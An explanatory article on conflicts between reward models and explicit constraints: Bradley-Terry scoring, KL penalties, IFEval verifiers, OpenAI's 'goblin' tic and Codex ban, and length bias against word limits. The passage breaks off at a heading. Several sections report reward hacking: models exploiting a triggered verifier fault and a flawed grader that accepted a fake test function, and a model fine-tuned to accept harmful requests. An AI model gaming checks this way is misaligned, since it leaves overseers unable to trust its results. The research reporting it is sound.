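# When a reward model's preferences conflict with an explicit constraint in text generation

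## Reward models, checkable constraints and how they come to disagree

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text in answer to a prompt. Many prompts have two parts. The *request*, written x, is the task, such as explaining why the sky is blue. The *constraint*, written c, is an explicit rule the answer must obey, such as a word limit or a ban on some word. An answer can do well on one part and badly on the other. Developers have far too many answers to read, so they use software to judge most of them.

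A *reward model* is a neural network that predicts how much people would like an answer and expresses that prediction as a number, the *reward score*. Developers train it on a large collection of human choices between answers. A *verifier* is an ordinary program, often a few lines long, that checks whether an answer obeys the constraint. The two should usually agree, since people dislike having their instructions ignored. But they can disagree, for example when the answer with the highest reward score contains a word the constraint forbids, or when an answer passes the verifier but is uninformative.

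### Learning a score from pairs of answers

Because quality is hard to define but fairly easy to recognise, developers collect comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In an early experiment of this type, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors to read pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and pick the better one. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the same method applied to general instructions, in which labelers compared outputs and a reward model learned to predict their choices.

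A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects such choices to scores. Write r₁ and r₂ for the reward scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 is then

P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two answers score 9 and 7, the gap is 2, and 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) is about 0.88, so the formula predicts that about 88 people in 100 would choose the answer that scored 9. A gap of 1 gives about 73 in 100, and a gap of zero gives an even split.

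Training uses the formula in reverse, to find scores that fit the choices people made. An algorithm adjusts the network until the formula gives those choices the highest possible probability. Each pair adds a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual choice. If the rater picked the 9-point answer, the penalty is about 0.13. If the rater picked the 7-point answer, it is about 2.13, and the algorithm responds by narrowing the gap between the two scores.

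The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions. For this reason, Liu and colleagues treat the scores as meaningful only for comparing and ranking answers. A score of 9 is neither good nor bad in itself, and a reward model trained this way has no built-in threshold for an acceptable answer.

To build a reward model, engineers usually take an existing language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. In the simplest version, the new layer computes a weighted sum of several thousand internal features of the prompt and answer (4,096 in LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta). *SparseRM* (2025) distinguishes these *scalar* reward models from *generative* ones, which write comments on the answer.

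### Training, choosing, evaluating

The classic use of a reward model is in reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Without a brake, the language model can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers usually add a *KL penalty*: a cost, with strength β, for drifting away from the *reference policy*, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The algorithm then tries to maximise

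average reward score − β × KL distance from the reference policy

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution. The ideal new model produces each answer with its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that everything sums to one. Suppose the reference policy writes the 9-point answer and the 7-point answer equally often. With β = 1 the new model writes the 9-point answer about 7.4 times as often as the other. With β = 0.5 the ratio is about 55. A weak penalty can turn a modest gap in score into near-certainty.

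A reward model is also useful without further training. A system can draw several answers from a language model and return the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N.

The remaining use of reward models is evaluation. To find out whether model M writes better than model N, researchers can average the reward scores of their answers instead of paying people to read them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used one "gold" reward model in place of human raters throughout. Many evaluators now use an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to rate or compare answers. Reward models and LLM judges do such similar jobs that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested them side by side in *REWARDBENCH 2*. Either can measure *response quality*, meaning how well an answer meets the request.

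### Constraints and the programs that check them

Constraints come in two broad types. A *lexical constraint* governs which words or characters appear, and a *structural constraint* governs length, layout or format. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of answering only with yes or no and of mentioning the word "abracadabra" at least three times. Many instructions fall outside both types because no program could check whether a response follows them. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) mentions one such instruction, "Write with a funny tone", and excludes it.

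The IFEval benchmark uses only constraints that a simple program can check. It has 25 constraint templates with slots to fill in, such as "answer with at most N words", "use exactly N bullet points", "do not include these keywords", "use no commas" and "wrap the entire output in JSON". The IFEval team appended one to three constraints to each base request, filtered out combinations that made no sense, had a language model reword the prompts and then edited them by hand, which left 541 prompts. IFEval measures *constraint satisfaction*, the share of answers that pass the verifier. It reports this both per constraint and per prompt, where an answer has to satisfy every constraint to count.

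In 2023 GPT-4 passed 76.9% of the prompts. By late 2025 scores on the benchmark were close to the maximum, and Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured 95.9% for GPT-5 in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They also wrote ten close variants of every prompt, changing the wording, the number in the rule or some side detail, and counted a success only if the model passed all ten. GPT-5 was the most reliable model on this stricter measure, but its score still fell by 18.3% in relative terms. Even a nearly perfect pass rate therefore depends partly on how the prompts are phrased.

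Writing a verifier takes judgment, because a plain text match can reject an answer that follows the instruction. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts that sentence in bold, the added asterisks make the match fail. For such cases, IFEval has a *loose* score as well as a *strict* one. The loose score checks eight versions of the answer, covering every combination of keeping or removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the answer if any version passes. This accepts some good answers that the strict score rejects, but also some bad ones, because an answer over its word limit may fall within it once the first line is removed.

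A ban on a word raises a similar difficulty. A ban on "light", for example, may or may not cover "sunlight". In the test file that Google Research published with IFEval, one test forbids "gene" and "transform" but requires the program to pass a paragraph about the "Generative Pre-trained Transformer". The check therefore matches only whole words, ignoring capitals. A *substring check*, which searches for the letters anywhere, would fail the same paragraph. Both checks are reasonable ways to interpret "do not use this word", and users usually don't say which one they mean.

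*CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark of the same type for Brazilian Portuguese, reports a hand audit of 100 of its verifier's results. The human auditors agreed with the verifier in 92 cases. In the other 8, the verifier had failed an answer that the auditors passed. None of its 53 passes was wrong, but about one in six of the answers it failed were fine.

The audit covers one benchmark, and other verifiers err differently. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatically computed rewards, with much of the evidence coming from mathematics and code. Mathematics checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers in unexpected notation. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites mathematically identical to the reference answer. Tests for code err mostly by passing faulty programs. Gupta and Joshi think that whether a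 checker tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones depends on what it actually tests and who built it.

### Four answers about the sky

Suppose a user writes, "In one sentence, explain why the sky is blue. Do not use the word 'light'." A language model produces four answers, and a reward model scores them. The scores here are invented.

| | Answer | Reward score | Whole-word check | Substring check |
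|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Air scatters blue light far more than red light, so blue reaches us from the whole sky. | 9 | fails | fails |
| B | Air scatters the blue part of sunlight far more than the red part, so blue reaches us from the whole sky. | 8 | passes | fails |
| C | Air scatters short blue waves from the sun far more than long red ones, so blue reaches us from the whole sky. | 7 | passes | passes |
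| D | Because of the air. | 3 | passes | passes |

A is the plainest explanation, but it breaks the rule. B is nearly as plain, and whether it passes depends on which program the developer wrote. C obeys the rule on any reading, but its sentence is slightly heavier. D also obeys the rule but explains almost nothing.

### Why a broken rule can still score highest

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) splits a reward model's internal activity into features that a person can read, and shows the reward score as a weighted sum of them. One feature with a positive weight responds to passages that offer guidance and support, including closing lines like "feel free to let me know!". Another responds to mathematical reasoning. If the model represents "this answer contains a word that the user banned" at all, that is one feature among many, and high scores on the others can outweigh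 it.

In effect, the sum lets a response make up for breaking the rule by scoring well elsewhere. A leads C by 2 points after whatever deduction the reward model has already made for the word "light". That deduction would have to grow by more than 2 points to put A below C, and by more than 6 to put it below D. A user who means the ban literally would not accept a banned word in exchange for any gain in clarity.

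A's high score need not be a mistake by the reward model. Suppose 100 raters compare A with C, and 88 choose A because they read for clarity and either miss the banned word or do not care about it. The Bradley-Terry formula fits those choices with exactly the gap in the table. The reward model would then summarize its raters' choices accurately, even though A breaks the rule. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard formula assumes that all raters share one set of preferences. The choices of the 12 raters who took the ban seriously only make the gap slightly smaller.

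This outcome isn't mathematically inevitable. A reward model receives the whole prompt, including the constraint, so it can learn to penalize violations heavily if its training pairs support that. If raters rejected the rule-breaking answer 999 times in 1,000, the gap would be about 6.9 points in favor of the compliant answer. The result depends on how often the two answers in a training pair differed in whether they followed a constraint, and on how strictly the raters enforced it.

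The verifier goes wrong for the opposite reason. It uses only the answer and the banned word, not the request, so it gives C and D the same result. A text needs to contain very little to pass this kind of check. One test in Google Research's test file requires the word-count program to accept "d3sCRi7 lArge lAnguagE M0del w1tH 20 w0RdS." as a text of fewer than eight words. This is correct, since the text has seven words, but the program doesn't check whether they are worth reading.

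The two tools also produce different kinds of result. Reward scores rank answers but don't set a cutoff for acceptability. The verifier separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, without ranking the answers within either group. Anyone who has to return a single answer needs a further rule for combining the two results, which neither tool provides.

### Two proxies, and what happens under pressure

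Reward models and verifiers are both *proxies*, measurable quantities that developers optimise in place of what they really want. This is easier to forget with a verifier because it returns a definite yes or no. But the user who banned "light" had some purpose, and the right check depends on it. A substring check suits a word game in which "sunlight" loses the round, while a whole-word check probably suits an editor who has seen the word too often on the page. Neither program has access to the user's purpose, so a verifier can be a proxy even for the rule it checks.

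*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes both reward models and verifiers as lossy compressions of what people want. Compression gives very different answers the same score, as the verifier does with C and D, and nothing in that score leads a training algorithm to favour the better answer when the worse one is easier to produce. The paper connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

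*Over-optimization* means optimizing a proxy so far that the real goal suffers. OpenAI produced it deliberately in its work on summarization. The team varied the KL penalty to optimize models to different degrees against the same reward model, then asked people to judge the summaries. As optimization increased, quality rose and then fell. For a post by a 28-year-old who wondered whether it was too late to take up gymnastics, the over-optimized summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The reward model's training pairs contained nothing like this, so its high score for such text was little evidence of quality.

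*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates an earlier finding that true quality at first grows roughly as the square root of the KL distance from the reference policy, then declines beyond some point. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a KL penalty raised the proxy score that a model reached at a given distance, with no measurable gain in the gold score. The penalty can keep a model from moving too far from the reference policy, but on that evidence it does not improve true quality at a given distance.

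Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make answers worse. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest example, a proxy that is wrong by the same constant for every answer. It still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. Errors do harm when they favour answers that the optimizer can reach. Wahi also notes that a fault can exist before any optimization. This is true of the sky example, where A outranks C in the first batch of answers and training or selection would only make A more common.

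Training can also exploit errors in verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which a verifier made random errors and others in which a specific trigger caused the errors. Random errors sometimes did surprisingly little harm. With rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, one model still scored 72.0% on a standard mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards, although another model collapsed at 30%. In a separate set of arithmetic tasks, researchers planted a fault that made the verifier accept wrong answers containing the word "python". The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound verifier.

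## OpenAI's goblins: a word that training rewarded and an instruction forbade

In the sky example, the reward score and the constraint apply to the same answer at the same moment, but in a case OpenAI published in April 2026, they applied at different times. A reward used in training made the word "goblin" more and more common in the company's models, and one of those models later received a written instruction to avoid it.

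OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's habit of using goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors for ordinary things became visible with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. TidBITS, in *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026), quotes a later example from a conversation about a slide presentation, in which ChatGPT described converting the file as "just a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie".

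Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI examined it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the check. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

### A reward for one personality

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern in where it occurred. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which was set by a *system prompt*, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. For the "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI instructed the model to be a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The part of the prompt that OpenAI published doesn't mention creatures. Yet this personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses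 and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its responses had about 78 times as many mentions on average as ChatGPT's other responses.

OpenAI had trained its models by reinforcement learning with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. Researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare how that reward scored answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". Answers with either word scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

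That figure is a share of datasets, and OpenAI does not report how many extra points an answer got for mentioning the creatures. Even a small bonus could have had a large effect. With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1), an extra 0.2 points would multiply the frequency of a goblin answer relative to an otherwise equal one by about 7.4.

The comparison also doesn't prove that the word itself earned the bonus. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have tracked the playfulness. A cleaner test would replace "goblin" with "problem" in the same answer and score both versions. The distinction makes little difference to the model's habits, because training raises the probability of the whole high-scoring answer, including words that didn't affect the score. OpenAI's outline of the mechanism starts with a reward for playful style, where some of the rewarded examples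 happened to contain a verbal tic.

Under the Nerdy prompt, a goblin metaphor is arguably a good answer. The problem was that the metaphors also turned up everywhere else.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but researchers who tracked the words during training found that mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. For example, if the rate under the prompt tripled from 1 in 100 answers to 3 in 100, a rate of 1 in 10,000 without it would have risen to about 3 in 10,000. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so training it on one can change the other.

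Reusing the model's outputs as training data can then amplify the habit. During reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, and more and more of them mention creatures. Developers use some of these answers for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate the text it is given. Once the answers are separated from the Nerdy prompt, the model learns from them to use creature metaphors in ordinary writing. It then produces more such answers, some of which can also become training examples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". On further investigation, it also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI does not estimate how much of the increase came from this loop and how much from direct transfer.

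In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. GPT-5.5 launched without that personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a similar spread by fine-tuning small open models on thousands of answers that all mentioned goblins. When they taught the habit under only one system prompt, such as one for a nerdy mentor, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under that prompt and 0.4% under others.

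The result changed when a model had already learned the habit without a system prompt. After that earlier training, the rate under other prompts was 46.4%, and further training under only one prompt raised it to 68.0%. So the effect of training under one prompt can spread to other prompts if the model already has the habit, even though it can stay contained in a fresh model. This fits OpenAI's loop, although these models learned from examples written to include goblins, not from a reward.

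### The ban in Codex

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees who tested the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added a line to Codex's instructions to the model. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the line on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The line bans mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Gizmodo reported in *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* that the line appears twice.

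This is a lexical constraint with an exception, so a word search cannot check whether the model followed it. A user who asks Codex for a fantasy game with goblin enemies, for example, needs the word "goblin". The open-ended part of the list is even harder to check in a coding tool, where Python is a language, pandas is a data library and cat is a command that prints files. A search for animal names would flag all three, and a search for only the six named creatures would miss a kobold. OpenAI had the same problem when it looked for more tic words, because most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

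In their review *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how often a word occurs separately from how often a reader judges it unnecessary. Suppose 30 of 1,000 Codex responses contain "goblin", and 12 of those 30 are about a fantasy game, where the word is relevant. Then 3% of responses contain the word, but only 1.8% break the ban. A program can count the responses that contain "goblin", but someone has to read them to decide which ones break the ban. An LLM judge could do the reading, but its judgment of relevance would also be a proxy.

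### Evidence that models obeyed

OpenAI gives no figure for how often GPT-5.5 broke the rule, and nobody else seems to have published one. The nearest thing is a small test in *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Several GPT models answered short questions ten times each, with and without the Codex instructions. The table shows how many of the ten answers were "goblin" for two of the questions.

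| Model | Favorite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n": no instructions | Same question, Codex instructions | Creature that starts with "G": no instructions | Same question, Codex instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI wrote the ban for, produced no goblins in either condition, so the ban had nothing to suppress in that model, although the drop from 8 to 0 looks like compliance. GPT-5.4's rise from 0 to 3 isn't clearly a violation, because a goblin is a relevant answer to a question about creatures, and that question also told the model to ignore its system prompt.

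The test also cannot separate the effect of the ban from that of the rest of the Codex instructions, which are more than 3,500 words long. The instructions changed answers in ways that the ban does not obviously explain. When the author asked whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without the instructions and "good" all ten times with them.

In May, after the story broke, TidBITS reported goblins in ChatGPT's output. OpenAI describes adding the instruction against them to Codex, so these goblins are not evidence that the ban failed.

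Zhao and colleagues included OpenAI's ban, word for word, among their test prompts, but in the text they report the result only as part of an average over many prompts. Two of their other experiments show how well an instruction can counteract a trained habit. In the first, a small model trained to accept harmful requests did so 100% of the time. A system prompt telling it to refuse cut the rate to 26.2%, compared with 0% for the untrained model.

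In the other, they rewarded a model for solving programming problems, using a flawed grader that also accepted programs with a fake test function. The trained model cheated in this way on 41.8% of new problems with no system prompt and on 53.6% with a system prompt that told it not to. The rates varied by several percentage points between runs, so the increase may be noise, but there is no sign that the instruction helped.

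A ban may also reduce the words it lists without reducing similar ones. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examined an AI companion whose prompt forbade poetic language and listed specific words to avoid. The listed words were 9 to 15 times rarer per character in conversation, where the ban applied, than in the companion's self-narratives, where it did not. Sensory words that were not on the list still appeared at more than twice the human participants' rate. The prompts for the two kinds of text also differed in other ways, so the ban may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI's phrase "other animals or creatures" extends its ban to similar words, but it also makes the rule harder to check.

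### Repairing the prompt or the training

The instruction's advantage was that OpenAI could add it after the model was trained. But the model still had the habit, so the instruction works only where it is included in the prompt. Gizmodo describes chat logs from a Google employee who ran GPT-5.5 in a different agent program, OpenClaw. At least one of his agents had used "goblin" several times in a single day, apparently where a person might say "thingy". OpenAI also published a command that removes the lines about goblins from the Codex instructions, for users who want the goblins back.

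To remove the habit, OpenAI had to change how it trains models, dropping the reward that favored creatures and filtering training data containing creature words. Such changes affect a future model in every product, whether or not a prompt mentions goblins. The filter can also be less precise than a verifier. If it throws out a few good stories about frogs, the model still has plenty of other text to learn from, whereas a verifier with the same fault rejects an answer that a user wanted. Blocking the word outright while the model writes would also prevent some answers that users wanted.

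It is hard to tell from public evidence whether the new training worked. OpenAI doesn't report how often a model trained after the repair mentions goblins, and Wu and colleagues, who reviewed material up to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

Zhao and colleagues tested another repair. They left the reward or the examples unchanged and added a KL penalty for changes in how the model answers without a system prompt. They taught a model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Without the penalty, it mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. With the penalty, the rates were 61.0% and 4.5%.

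In the programming experiment, the same kind of penalty reduced cheating to at most 0.2% under all four prompts tested. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, close to the 45.4% reached without a penalty. An ordinary KL penalty, applied under the training prompt, also stopped the cheating, but accuracy was only 40.7%, up from 38.0% before training. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that a developer could reward a style in one personality without spreading it to the others.

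### The em dash

ChatGPT also uses em dashes frequently, a habit that is much easier to check because a program only has to search for one character. Users had long been unable to stop it, even by asking explicitly, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI finally fixes ChatGPT's 'em dash' problem*. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT now obeyed users who banned em dashes in their custom instructions. He called this a "small but happy win", as Storyboard18 reported in *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users* (2025), but gave no failure rate.

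Mustafa Ocal, a computer scientist at Florida International University who works on detecting AI-generated text, said in a June 2026 interview that OpenAI's models had become better at following "no em dash" instructions but that their default behavior had not changed much (Drucker, 2026, *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?*). He attributes the models' use of the dash to the admired authors and journalists in the training text, and his explanation does not involve a reward model.

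Ocal also thinks that forbidding the dash pushes a model away from its most polished phrasings, which can make the writing a bit flatter. He offers no measurements, but if he is right, a program that searches for the dash would not detect this loss of quality.

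## Word limits and the preference for longer answers

A word limit is almost as easy to check as a ban on em dashes, since a program only has to count. But it conflicts with the best-documented bias of reward models, which often give longer answers higher scores. The bias is partly reasonable, because a longer answer can cover more, but when the user has asked for a short answer, it can favor one that exceeds the limit.

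### How training came to reward length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gain from reinforcement learning came from longer answers. They trained a small Llama model on three sets of preference data. On general questions, where people had rated the answers, the model's average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and its reward score rose. When they compared scores only among answers of similar length, just 2% of the gain remained. On technical questions, where the preferences came from upvotes, 53% remained.

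Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. On the general questions, LLM judges preferred the resulting model to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained on the real reward. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model did not have the same effect. Those answers won only 48% of the time, although they were longer. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the trained model had to become more descriptive.

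The raters had only a slight preference for length. The longer answer won 55.7% of the pairs of general answers, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.23 points between longer and shorter answers under the Bradley-Terry formula. Yet among answers to the same prompt, reward score and length had a correlation of 0.72. The reward model had learned little from most pairs, and the pairs it predicted most confidently were mostly ones where the longer answer won. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation but reduced the reward model's accuracy in predicting the raters' choices from 61.5% to 52.6%, which suggests it had learned little besides length.

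Newer models are less consistent in preferring longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on solutions to math problems. An older model picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the verbose one and 49.5% of the time when it was the concise one. Four newer reward models did better when the correct solution was concise. Most of the five LLM judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) favored longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favored shorter ones.

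Training can also reward longer answers without using any human comparisons. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work on training with rubrics, which are checklists for grading an answer. Items that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers satisfied more of them.

### What an extra clause is worth

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, tested the preference on single sentences. They took 424 sentences containing "rather than" from research papers on language processing and made two altered versions of each. An invented example shows the pattern:

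- **Original:** We train on real recordings rather than synthetic speech.
- **Neutral clause:** We train on real recordings from local radio stations.
- **Deleted:** We train on real recordings.

Four reward models from one family scored each version as a reply to a request for the paper's next sentence. All four gave the original a higher average score than the version without the clause.

That difference alone does not show why the original scores higher, because deleting the clause removes words, information and a contrast at once. The neutral clause is a control that restores the length without the contrast. For the smallest reward model, the original scored 0.88 points higher than the deleted version, and the neutral version scored 0.62 points higher than the deleted version. So about 70% of the gain came from having some clause of that length in the sentence. For the other three models,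 the share was between 54% and 65%.

Most of the apparent preference for "rather than" was a preference for more text. The rest of the gain could come from the contrast or from the original clause's particular content. The control also doesn't isolate word count, since a neutral clause adds information too.

Readers did not always welcome the extra text. Three of the four models rewarded the clause more in recent sentences where one annotator had found it annoying, although a second annotator's labels showed no such difference.

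None of these prompts set a limit, so the extra text broke no rule.

### Testing models against a limit

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan, Kulikov et al., 2024) added explicit word limits to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. For each of 802 requests, the limit was the word count of the shortest of three strong models' answers. Every limit was therefore achievable, but most answers would exceed it by default. The table compares results with and without the instruction to stay within the limit.

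| Model | Average words, no limit stated | Average words, limit stated | Answers over the limit, not stated | Answers over the limit, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 277 | 187 | 77.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 282 | 180 | 77.8% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 219 | 183 | 57.8% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 302 | 154 | 84.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 303 | 145 | 88.6% | 7.0% |

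The word-limit instruction shortened every model's answers, but by very different amounts. Llama 3 8B, the smallest of these models, wrote the longest answers without a limit, yet it broke the fewest limits. A tendency to write long answers evidently doesn't prevent a model from following a limit.

In this benchmark, an answer over the word limit loses automatically. If it fits, an LLM judge compares it with the shortest of the three original answers. The judge sees the request without the limit, so any preference it has for longer answers still favors models that use the full word limit, as the baseline answer always does.

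An answer can also stay under a word limit without being useful. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a person asked one of their models for help with handwriting. With a limit of 20 words, the model replied "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!" and gave no advice. With a limit of 40, it suggested practicing regularly, watching posture and grip, and using guidelines.

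### Reversing the preferred answer

Yuan and colleagues' remedy was to change the training pairs. Suppose raters preferred a 100-word answer to a 60-word one. The method adds two versions of the prompt. One has a limit of 110 words, which both answers satisfy, so the 100-word answer still wins. The other has a limit between the two lengths, say 80 words, so the 60-word answer wins. If raters had preferred the shorter answer, it wins under either limit.

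The team trained on both these pairs and the originals with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. After ordinary DPO, a Llama 2 70B model went over the word limit in 65.8% of its answers. Adding the new pairs cut that to 7.1% and raised the model's win rate on the benchmark from 4.6% to 13.6%. Its answers did not get shorter when the prompt set no limit, averaging 220 words compared with 211 after ordinary DPO.

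A variant of DPO that penalizes long answers made answers shorter overall, but the model still broke 45.0% of the word limits. When the researchers cut every limit to a tenth of its size, the model trained with ordinary DPO exceeded nearly all of them, and the length penalty made little difference. The model trained on the reversed pairs still exceeded fewer than 10%.

### Short and long targets

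*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on targets from 16 to 8,192 words. For exact targets, an answer of the right length scores 100, one that is 10% too long scores about 82, and one that is 10% too short scores about 61. The benchmark penalizes answers less for being too long because a user can cut them.

For targets of up to 128 words, OpenAI's o3-mini scored above 80 throughout and Gemini 2.5 Pro above 70, while eight models scored below 60. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 81 at 256 words to 37 at 2,048 words. No model stayed above 40 for targets of 4,096 words or more. At 8,192 words, models stopped early or refused to write the text in more than 10% of cases on average.

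LIFEBench scores were much higher when the instruction gave a maximum. GPT-4o scored 97.0, though it broke 39.0% of the limits in Yuan and colleagues' test. Many of LIFEBench's maximums are so high that an ordinary answer falls below them, whereas Yuan and colleagues chose limits that most answers would break.

These models date from early 2025 or before. *Length Value Model* (2026) uses a version of the benchmark with targets in tokens, so its scores are not comparable with the original ones. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, with maximums from 50 to 1,000 words. Every model's average answer length was below the maximum at every setting. With a limit of 50 words the averages ranged from 36 to 49, and with a limit of 200 they ranged from 107 to 190. The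 study doesn't report how many individual answers went over the limit, and many could have where the average was 49 words.

The 1,000-word maximum made every model write more than it did with no limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 422 words to 881. The models apparently treated the maximum partly as a suggested length.

### Preference or poor counting?

A model may miss a word limit because training made it favor long answers, or because it counts words poorly. A preference for length should make answers too long but rarely too short. Poor counting should cause errors in both directions. Those errors should grow with the length of the text and matter less when the target is a range.

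The evidence suggests that models miss exact word counts because they have trouble counting. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Eleven models got the count right 49.5% of the time and missed by 0.71 words on average. In a repeat of the test, 31.5% of answers were too short and 19.3% were too long, the opposite of what a preference for length would produce. When six of the models could use anything from 8 to 12 words, they succeeded 89.4% of the time.

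Counting also gets harder as texts get longer. Zhang and colleagues asked models to add a word count to their answers. In the four examples they present, models given short targets wrote too many words and reported fewer than they had written. Models given long targets wrote too few words and reported more than they had written. One model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported the requested word count even when its answer was a different length. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found that three small models estimated length less accurately as their texts grew. Llama 3.1 8B estimated word counts more accurately than token counts, and followed word limits better than token limits.

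Some models can compensate by reasoning before they answer. Zhang and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet draft a text, count its words and revise it, which helped somewhat with short targets but failed with long ones. Zhan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off, so their results may understate what the model can do.

A model that counts badly can still stay under a maximum by leaving a margin. Grok 4 averaged only 107 words under a limit of 200. Poor counting is therefore a weak explanation for a model that exceeds half of its limits. Yuan and colleagues' remedy supports this, since it changed which answers were preferred in training and gave the model no tool for counting. This isn't proof, because the new pairs may also have taught the model roughly how long 80 words is. But the length penalty reduced violations much less than the reversed pairs did, which suggests that the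 main problem was a failure to connect the limit in the prompt with the length of the answer.

Zhan and colleagues found that the wording of a word limit also affects whether models meet it. Nine models produced the right count 54.9% of the time when told "Answer using exactly N words", but only 36.7% of the time when told "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". The second wording doesn't make counting harder or give models more reason to write at length, so some misses must come from how models process the instruction.

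A program that counts words for the model could fix many of the cases where it narrowly misses an exact word count, but would do less for a model that can detect it is over the limit and keeps writing.

### Correcting scores for length

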